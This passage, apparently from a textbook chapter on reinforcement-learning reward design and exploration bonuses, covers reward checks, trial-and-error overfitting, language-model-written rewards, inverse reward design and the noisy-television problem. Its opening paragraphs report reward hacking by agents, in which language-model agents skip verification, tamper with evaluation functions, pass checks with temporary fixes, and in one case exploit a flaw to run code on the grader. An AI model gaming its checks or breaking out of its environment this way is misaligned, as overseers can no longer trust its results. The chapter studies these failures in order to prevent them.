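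Some failures depend on both the reward function and the environment. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. If the targets had not reappeared, the same reward might have worked. A designer therefore can't judge a reward function without knowing the environment it will be used in.

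The distinction still matters when fixing a reward, because improving the scoring rule doesn't help if the agent can access the program that applies it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests language-model agents on repairing faults in computer systems. Some agents looked for ways to pass the automatic checks without making the intended repair, for example by substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix. Better checks could catch that. In an earlier version of one task, however, an agent used a security flaw in the environment to run code on the grading system.

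*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often language models take such shortcuts in multi-step tasks with software tools. A model can, for example, skip a verification step or tamper with the functions that evaluate its work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across models. Simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without reducing the number of tasks completed. But models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions, so a low exploit rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on difficult ones.

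### Checks before training

A designer can use arithmetic to find many errors in a reward before any training. For example, the driving reward from the previous section gives 1 per kilometre of progress and −100 for a crash.

One way to check a reward is to write down trajectories whose ranking nobody would dispute and compare their returns. Knox and colleagues compare a car that stays parked with a car that crashes halfway to its destination. On a 20 km trip, the driving reward ranks them correctly, with 0 for staying parked and $10 - 100 = -90$ for the crash. On a 300 km trip, the crash returns $150 - 100 = 50$ and ranks above staying parked. The designer's answers to the "would you rather" questions implied this, but it is much harder to overlook when the two trips are written out.

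Knox and colleagues applied this check in the review of 19 driving papers mentioned earlier. They examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those the crash had a higher return than staying parked.

Passing this check is not enough, because a real decision to drive is a gamble. The indifference test asks what risk of a crash would make driving exactly as good as staying at home. To keep the sums simple, suppose that a crash forfeits the reward for the distance covered, so that a 20 km trip returns 20 if it succeeds and −100 if it doesn't. With crash risk $p$, the two options are equal when

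$$20(1-p) - 100p = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

An agent that maximises this return prefers driving to staying at home at any crash risk below one in six. The designer can also start from an acceptable risk and solve for the penalty $c$:

$$c = \frac{20(1-p)}{p}$$

| Highest crash risk at which driving should beat staying home | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 trips | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 19,980 |
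| 1 in 1,000,000 trips | about 20 million |

Few people would guess 20 million, and this is the main reason to do the calculation.

Knox and colleagues ran a version in which the crash comes halfway and the car keeps the reward for the distance it has covered. They converted the results into kilometres per crash to compare them with human drivers. The driving reward above comes out at 100 km per crash for any length of trip, which equals its crash weight. None of the nine published rewards required driving as safe as that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, driving would still score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, and they accept that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

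A crash penalty of 20 million may stop an agent from learning to drive, because a beginner crashes often and its best option would be never to move. Knox and colleagues respond that the true reward describes the task, which doesn't change as the driver improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a smaller penalty and raising it to its true value, as an explicit, temporary form of shaping.

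Comparing trajectories also catches simple mistakes. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reports a study in which twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm working on a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise their rewards, but two of the rewards still had the wrong sign on the distance term, so the robot earned reward for moving away from the cabinet. Comparing a trajectory that approaches the cabinet with one that retreats from it would have exposed the error.

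Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, turn such comparisons into a score. A person picks the better trajectory in each of many pairs, and the program counts how often the reward function agrees. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ disagree and there are no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

With 12 agreements out of 15, for example, it is 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

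They tried this with 11 practitioners, who set eight weights for a spacecraft-landing game. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips and the returns that their current weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The difference is also curious, since the score only summarised returns that everyone could already see. The participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

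Designers can also script a deliberately bad policy and see how it scores. For a car, the script might stay parked, drive in circles, repeat one action or crash at once. The previous section described a reward with an added penalty of 2 per minute, under which crashing immediately scored higher than completing a three-hour trip. A designer who ran the crash script would have found this within seconds. If a bad policy scores nearly as well as a good one, the reward is not yet ready for training.

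### Checks during training

Once training starts, the designer should log the evaluation measure separately from the return. If the return is high but the evaluation measure is poor, the problem is probably in the reward or the environment. If both are poor, the agent may not have learned yet. Knox and colleagues found that of eight driving papers with shaped rewards, only three reported the return. Readers of the other five can't tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized them too little.

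The evaluation measure can be a list of things that should never happen. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), Jerry He and Anca Dragan asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for simplified driving tasks and judged the resulting behaviour by seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. They treated these criteria as unit tests, the automatic checks that programmers run on software, and deliberately left them out of the reward's features. A failed test that is added to the reward as a penalty is no longer an independent check, because the agent then trains on it.

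When a designer notices odd behaviour in the log or a video, Knox and colleagues suggest testing whether the reward encourages it. The designer edits the recorded trajectory as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. These checks have to continue throughout training, because an agent may become skilled enough to find a loophole only late in training.

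### Revising by trial and error

Two surveys found that researchers commonly design rewards by trial and error. Eight of the author teams in the driving review told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

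Booth and colleagues tested whether trial and error produces a reward that suits only the algorithm it was tuned with. They used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. On each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the evaluation measure is the number of those steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

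Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by the evaluation measure. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience alters the agent's estimates, gave 0.11.

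They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, and the correlations between the resulting rankings ran from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of the differences between rankings are probably noise, since each rank is based on only ten runs. But the largest gaps remained over many more runs. Averaged over 1,000 runs, one reward kept the agent fed for roughly 94,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and only about 13,000 with 0.99.

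In the other half of the study, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

Booth and colleagues then tested the participants' rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They called a participant's final reward overfit if one of that person's earlier rewards clearly outperformed it with at least one of the algorithms. By that standard, 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfit. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and chose another that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

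The participants had good reason to tune the reward to the algorithm they submitted, because they knew that the researchers would train an agent with that algorithm and the submitted settings, and that a top-ten result paid a bonus. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence of how careless experts are. The practical danger is that someone else may later copy the reward into another project, or use it in a comparison of algorithms that would then unfairly favor the one it was tuned for.

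When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards made the intended behaviour optimal, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% made some other behaviour optimal, so no amount of training would have corrected the problem.

The participants' comments suggest why. Most of them (83%) ranked the conditions by how good each was in itself and turned that ranking into numbers, and only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever and never eat. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, for as long as the episode lasts. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of arriving before it gets thirsty,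 and once thirsty it gets −1 per step as it walks back to the water.

Booth and colleagues conclude that a designer should define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues likewise accept trial and error for shaping rewards, but accept it for the true reward only when watching the agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

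### Rewards written by language models

Trial and error is repetitive work, and language models can now do much of it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing the many systems that do this. Most of them follow the loop outlined in the previous section, with several candidate rewards in each round:

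1. A language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, and writes several reward functions as code.
2. A program checks that the code runs.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
4. The system scores the policies and usually keeps the best reward or rewards.
5. The model receives feedback on how training went, revises the reward, and the loop repeats.

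In one run of a system called Eureka, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how the value of each term in that reward had changed during training. Eureka selects rewards using the benchmark's own measure of success. Other systems don't have access to that measure. One of them, RDA, uses a vision-language model to judge frames from a video of the policy.

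The study compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA beat it on the fourth, which involved humanoid robots. Among the other methods, none was consistently best. Extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted the reward's weights rather than its structure.

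They then took 30 design choices, from published systems and from their own ideas, and switched each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the training snapshot that earned the highest return under that same reward, which need not be the last one
- giving the model its feedback in summarised form
- ranking rewards by task success
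- showing the model its last four turns of work

Neither advice on reward engineering nor showing the model the simulator's source code made a clear difference. The other 26 choices may still be useful, since the effects varied a lot between tasks and many estimates were inconclusive. But a few simple choices helped a lot. The researchers added five to RDA after trying 24 configurations on four tasks. Two versions of the resulting method ranked first and second overall, even when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

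One idea they dropped was an automated ranking check, which tested before training whether each new reward scored a scripted expert higher than a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 rewards. Comparing an expert with random behaviour can catch a reward with the wrong sign, but a competent language model seldom makes that mistake, so a useful check needs pairs of policies that are harder to rank.

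The loop also assumes that a fairly short training run shows which reward is best. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated cabinet task by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and comparing the results. While the agent was weak, the rankings were unstable or favoured a dense reward suited to early training. Later, a reward closer to the real task consistently ranked first. Starting with the dense reward and then switching raised the final success rate from 2% to 16%, averaged over eight runs. Switching later worked less well, and the best schedule varied when language models wrote the rewards, so there is no general rule for when to switch.

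The most important result from BIRD is that the benchmark scores matched human ratings of how fully the robot had completed the task well for simple arm tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but poorly for robots assisting a patient (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Two of the researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which system had produced them. On most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked.

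Of 67 learned humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the return that the benchmark counts as success. Raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. To test whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two silly policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies, so the problem was in the benchmark's reward, which experts had written. On another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

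The only raters were two of the paper's authors. They often disagreed about naturalness, with a correlation of 0.54 on the few clips that both rated, so small differences in their ratings are not reliable evidence. The disagreement matters less for the humanoids, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the scripted policies don't depend on anyone's opinion. The raters also gave the humanoids low marks for completion, so they didn't think that most of them were walking or crawling at all. The problem was therefore more than an ugly gait, which might be acceptable if the robot got where it was going.

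A model that judges videos may not catch this, because contact force is invisible on video and speed is hard to estimate. The judge in BIRD was least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, which are the most important to tell apart.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these checks rely on someone thinking of the right trajectory to test. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of taking it literally. The agent interprets that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

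In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because the places she has in mind contain none. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it will drive through because there is no penalty. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the places Alice considered, so her reward gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

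The method makes this precise by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\kappa \, \mathbb{E}[\text{true return in training} \mid \tilde r]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ is the true one. The expectation is the average return, measured by $r^*$, of an agent that follows $\tilde r$ in the training environment, and $\kappa$ represents how competent the designer is. The robot combines this formula with its prior beliefs to calculate the probability that each candidate is the true reward.

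It still has to decide how to act on that uncertainty. Suppose each step costs 1, and the robot can take five steps with one across lava, or nine steps around it. It considers three equally likely values for crossing lava:

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −5 | −15 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Around the lava | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

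A robot that maximises the average still drives across the lava, so its uncertainty has not helped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around. In their simulated grid worlds, this reliably avoided lava when the robot could recognise types of terrain, and it also worked when the robot saw only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava. It worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to explain behaviour planned on those categories using a weighted sum of the raw readings, and the categories are not such a sum.

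The method assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind and that the true reward is among the candidates, which in these experiments were all weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that the designer's reward works fairly well in the training environment and that the designer's mistakes are random, not systematic. Finally, the robot must be able to work out what behaviour each candidate reward would produce, which takes a lot of computation in anything more complex than a grid world.

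Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, and the pattern fits because many experts wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one. But 17% of the rewards failed even in the easy layout, and the formula also doesn't model the systematic error of ranking conditions without adding up the reward.

A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything its designer never mentioned will avoid lava, but it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to go back to the designer with questions. The method of He and Dragan partly does this. It looks for environments in which the current reward may cause bad behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward.

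Liu and colleagues keep the worst-case planning but drop the model of the designer. They assume only that the true reward has a given correlation with the written reward in the situations that a reference policy visits, and they train the agent for the worst reward consistent with that assumption. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad in other situations, so their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the ones the reference policy visits. Someone has to choose the correlation without being able to measure the true reward, and a lower value makes the agent stay closer to the reference policy.

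## Rewarding novelty, surprise and learning

A task reward can pass every check in the previous section and still be useless for training if the agent never receives it. For example, a lock might have 20 doors in a row, with two buttons at each door. One button opens the door, and the other sends the agent back to the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 for opening the last door and 0 otherwise.

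An agent that presses buttons at random gets through all 20 doors about once in a million attempts ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). Most attempts end after a press or two, so the first success takes about 2.1 million presses on average. Until then the agent has nothing to learn from. Real tasks can be nearly as bad. Random play in the game Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

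A designer could add hints, but writing good hints can require knowing the solution. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of navigation, where the designer would have to compute the shortest path to the goal, which is the task itself. Agents can also depend heavily on hints. In *MIMEx*, Lin and Jabri (2023) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up an object. It succeeded more than 80% of the time with a dense reward, but failed completely when they removed the reward for bringing its fingers close to the object.

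The intrinsic rewards in this section don't require anyone to know where the goal is.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward keeps a tally $N(s,a)$ of how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, including the current time, and pays

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some researchers use $1/N$, which falls to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. The reason for the square root is statistical. The error in an average of $N$ independent samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus tracks how uncertain the agent should still be about the action's outcome. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that older algorithms for small environments used bonuses of this form to guarantee efficient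 learning.

The bonus solves the lock by steering the agent towards buttons it hasn't tried. If the agent presses the left button at door 1 and goes back to the start, pressing left again would earn a bonus of only 0.71, but pressing right would earn 1. So it presses right, reaches door 2 and has two more untried buttons. Whenever a wrong press sends it back, it can walk through the doors it has already opened to reach another untried button.

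An agent that always heads for an untried button presses each wrong button at most once. A wrong press at door $k$ uses up $k$ presses, including the walk there, so even with the worst possible luck the agent needs only

$$(1 + 2 + \dots + 20) + 20 = 230$$

presses. A 21st door would add 22 presses to this total, whereas it would double the time that random pressing takes.

A real learner is less efficient because it has to learn from experience that an untried button is worth walking to. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 1 at door 20 is worth only 0.14 at door 1, so the agent may keep pressing buttons near the start until their bonuses have shrunk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same bonus is worth 0.83.

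Counting visits works poorly when states rarely repeat. Two video game screens that differ in one pixel are different states, so almost every screen has a count of 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed pseudo-counts, which are estimated from a density model instead of tallied. The model assigns each screen a probability based on the screens it has trained on. Training the model on a screen once more raises that screen's probability, and the size of the increase indicates how familiar the screen was.

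Let $\rho$ be the probability before this extra training and $\rho'$ the probability after. If the model had simply counted $N$ sightings among $n$ screens, the two would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If the probability doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the pseudo-count is about 1 and the bonus is about 1. If it rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99 and the bonus is 0.1. A screen the agent has never seen can have a high pseudo-count if the density model treats it as similar to familiar ones. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) gave the model greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels, so a small object that disappears at that size cannot make a screen count as new.

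### Rewarding prediction errors

The playroom agent described earlier earned its reward from prediction errors. An agent that sees through a camera can do the same with a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. But a camera image contains many details unrelated to the agent, such as drifting clouds, and a model that predicts pixels will make errors on all of them.

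The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, predicts learned features instead of pixels:

1. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a list of features.
2. An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training the encoder on this problem encourages it to keep what the agent's actions affect.
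3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A drifting cloud doesn't help to identify the action, so the encoder has no reason to represent it.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, chose a prediction problem that doesn't involve the environment's behaviour at all. They create a neural network $f$ with random weights and never train it. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the output of the first. The reward is its error:

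$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

A large error in predicting the random network's arbitrary output suggests that the observation is new, because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data.

Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test whether a good enough predictor would learn to copy the random network everywhere, which would remove the bonus even in places the agent had never been. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so the predictor did not simply learn to copy the random network on every input.

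The method needs careful scaling. The random network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and if that scale is wrong, its output may barely change from one observation to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract the running mean from each input, divide by the running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return.

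Lin and Jabri show that pseudo-counts, the curiosity module and random network distillation can all be described as hiding part of the data and measuring how badly a model predicts the hidden part. The methods differ in whether they hide part of the current state, the current features or the next features. Lin and Jabri's own method hides parts of a sequence of observations, so an unusual sequence can earn a bonus even if each observation in it is familiar.

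### Disagreement, information gain and learning progress

A large prediction error shows that the model was wrong, but it doesn't show whether more experience would help. Disagreement is a more direct measure of that. The agent trains several forward models that start from different random weights, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \operatorname{Var}_m\big[f_m(s,a)\big]$$

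The models' predictions tend to differ where the agent has little data, but they converge as the models train on more data from the same place.

Information gain expresses the same idea in terms of probabilities. The agent keeps a range of beliefs about how the environment works, and the reward is the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty, measured as entropy $H$. Calculating this exactly means updating all the beliefs after every step, and the result is available only once the agent has acted. Caron and colleagues instead calculate the gain to expect from an action before taking it. With $M$ models that each predict a probability distribution $p_m$ over outcomes, it is approximately

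$$r_{\text{int}} = H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m p_m\Big] - \tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m H[p_m]$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. Suppose the agent is at an untried door in the lock. Half of its models predict with certainty that the left button opens the door, and the other half predict with certainty that it doesn't. The average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0. The expected gain is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit, because pressing the left button will show which half is right. Now suppose the agent is about to toss a fair coin, and every model gives heads a probability of 50%. The average prediction is again 50/50, but each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain is $1 - 1 = 0$.

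Learning progress compares a model with its own past. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in prediction in 1991, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and a colleague developed the idea for robots in 2007. In its simplest form, the reward is the error before an update minus the error after it:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \text{error}_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \text{error}_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid storing and running the old model by training a second network to estimate that model's typical error for a given observation and action. The reward is this estimate minus the current model's error, with both errors on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small error gives the same reward as halving a large one. They also prove that comparing with a single old model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information, whereas comparing with an expected error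 cannot. The proof makes simplifying assumptions about the noise, and in practice the second network only approximates the expected error.

### The noisy-television problem

Suppose there is a television beside the first door of the lock, and a third button switches it to a random picture. An agent rewarded for its prediction error may never get past this door.

The reason is that the average squared error has two parts. If $g$ is the correct average outcome, $f$ is the model's prediction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, then

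$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o' - f \rVert^2 = \lVert g - f \rVert^2 + \sigma^2$$

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance and shrinks with experience. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, so more experience doesn't reduce it. If the next picture is random, the model can do no better than predict the average picture, and it will still be wrong every time.

The following invented numbers show what happens when the model trains equally on a new door and on the television:

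| Model updates | Error at the door | Progress at the door | Error at the television | Progress at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.70 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

At first the door gives a larger reward, so an agent rewarded for errors goes there. After one update the television gives more, and from then on it gives 0.50 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from watching it forever is 50. Another new door might give 0.80 once and less each time after that, so its return would be lower. An agent rewarded for progress has no reason to keep watching the television after the first update.

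Learned features solve the problem only if the noise is unrelated to the agent's actions. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls them an easy workaround, and they may well remove static on a distant screen. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture shows which button it pressed, so representing the picture helps the inverse model predict the agent's action.

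Count-based bonuses can fail too. The bonus will soon fade if the television has 30 channels, because the agent will have seen them all, but if it shows static, every picture is new and has a count of 1, so the bonus doesn't fade.

Random network distillation avoids one cause of the problem, because the random network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the predictor's error can in principle fall to zero. But the predictor may need to train on a very large number of random pictures before it can predict the output for a new one, and until then the agent keeps earning reward for watching the television.

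Rewarding disagreement between models should, in principle, keep an agent from being drawn to random noise, because all the models eventually predict the same average image. Rewarding information gain about the rules of the environment should also do this. Caron and colleagues prove that this information gain converges to zero under mild conditions, including that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the true rules.

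However, it matters what the information is about. Belikov gives the example of an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world, such as which side of a die is facing up. Each throw of a fair die provides $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ units of information, however often the agent has thrown it. The agent could therefore keep collecting the reward forever by throwing the die, without learning anything more about dice.

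Hou and colleagues compared several of these rewards in a version of Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They added an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited on average over five runs.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
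|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Learned features performed almost as well as the best method without noise but worst of all with it, which fits the remote-control argument. Adding noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but learning progress was not the best method in the quiet environment. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy environment is also uncertain, because its results varied considerably between runs.

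The fourth reward in the table is the model's prediction error minus its estimate of how noisy each outcome will be. With perfect estimates this would remove the television's appeal, but the agent has to watch a lot of noise to learn them. In a test with images of digits, the reward took about 400 training steps to reach zero for both predictable and random changes, and until then it differed between the two. Hou and colleagues' learning-progress reward took about 150 steps and was alike for both kinds of change throughout.

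Avoiding the noisy-television problem also takes more computation. Disagreement requires several models instead of one. Gaussian processes, which give more exact estimates of uncertainty, need time that grows with the cube of the number of observations unless they are approximated. Burda and colleagues rejected learning progress in 2018 because existing versions needed too much computation and were hard to scale. That objection is much weaker now, because Hou and colleagues' version needs only one extra network.

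An agent may need to plan to make good use of a reward. In another noisy version of Mountain Car, Caron and colleagues had an agent simulate sequences of actions with its learned models and choose those with high expected information gain. It reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs when the noise was constant, and in 18 of 20 when the noise varied from place to place. When the same planner used a reward for overall unpredictability, which includes noise, it succeeded in 10 runs with constant noise and 8 with varying noise. With constant noise, an agent that received the information-gain reward but did not plan never reached the goal within 1,000 steps. It received a bonus only for what it had already done, so it had to reach informative places by chance before it could learn to return to them.

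### Exploration in Atari games

Most of the early evidence for these rewards comes from Atari video games, where researchers add them to the game's score as an exploration bonus. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested a bonus for prediction errors on 14 games. The agents typically learned much faster than with random exploration, but in *Q\*bert* the bonus lowered the score. The game changed dramatically at one point and the model couldn't adapt quickly, so almost every state received a similar bonus, which gave the agent little guidance about where to go.

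*Montezuma's Revenge* became the main test. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent scored 6,600 points and found about half of the first level's 24 rooms. In 2018, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the rooms and occasionally finished the level. It was the first to beat the average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It trained on 1.97 billion frames of play, compared with 100 million for the pseudo-count agent.

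Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without showing them the score. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one found 21. In four of five runs with the best settings, they reached 6,700 points at some stage. They earned points because players must collect keys to reach new rooms, and collecting keys scores points. The scores didn't stay high, because an agent has no reason to keep collecting the same key once doing so is familiar.

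The agents explored more when their future intrinsic reward continued past "game over". If it stops there, a risky jump towards an unknown room could lose the agent all the intrinsic reward it expects later. Otherwise, dying only means playing through familiar rooms again, which give little intrinsic reward.

Researchers had changed the learning algorithms and the amount of training as well as the exploration bonuses, so the rising scores may not have come from better bonuses. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore tested each of several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow. They compared these with epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes acts at random.

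On *Montezuma's Revenge*, epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly. Random network distillation did no better than two older pseudo-count bonuses, and all three averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames. The curiosity module did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus.

On six other games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses did not differ visibly from epsilon-greedy exploration, except on *Gravitar*, where the bonuses did significantly worse. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses improved a few scores and reduced others by about as much. Neither tuning two of the bonuses on five different games nor training the agents on a billion frames changed this.

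The likely explanation is that many of the "hard" games were hard only for older algorithms. Researchers had classified them as hard because an earlier agent with random exploration couldn't score well on them, but Rainbow could. The study doesn't show whether Burda and colleagues' complete system was better than pseudo-counts, because Taïga and colleagues tested only its bonus and left out other techniques that had contributed to the system's score. But it shows that success on *Montezuma's Revenge* is weak evidence of how useful a bonus will be elsewhere.

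Other approaches soon outscored bonuses on that game. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* avoids most of the exploration problem by starting each episode from a selected point in a recorded human game. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues scored 400,000 points with Go-Explore, which stores promising positions, returns to one of them and explores from there. The ideal agent in the lock uses a similar strategy.

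Bonuses have also continued to improve. Hou and colleagues' learning-progress agent reached a substantial score on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while the other bonuses they tested needed at least 40 million. It also did best on four of six other games. When they made idle actions produce random images, its score on *Space Invaders* fell by only 4%, while the score of the agent that had done best on that game without the noise fell to zero.

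### Choosing a formula

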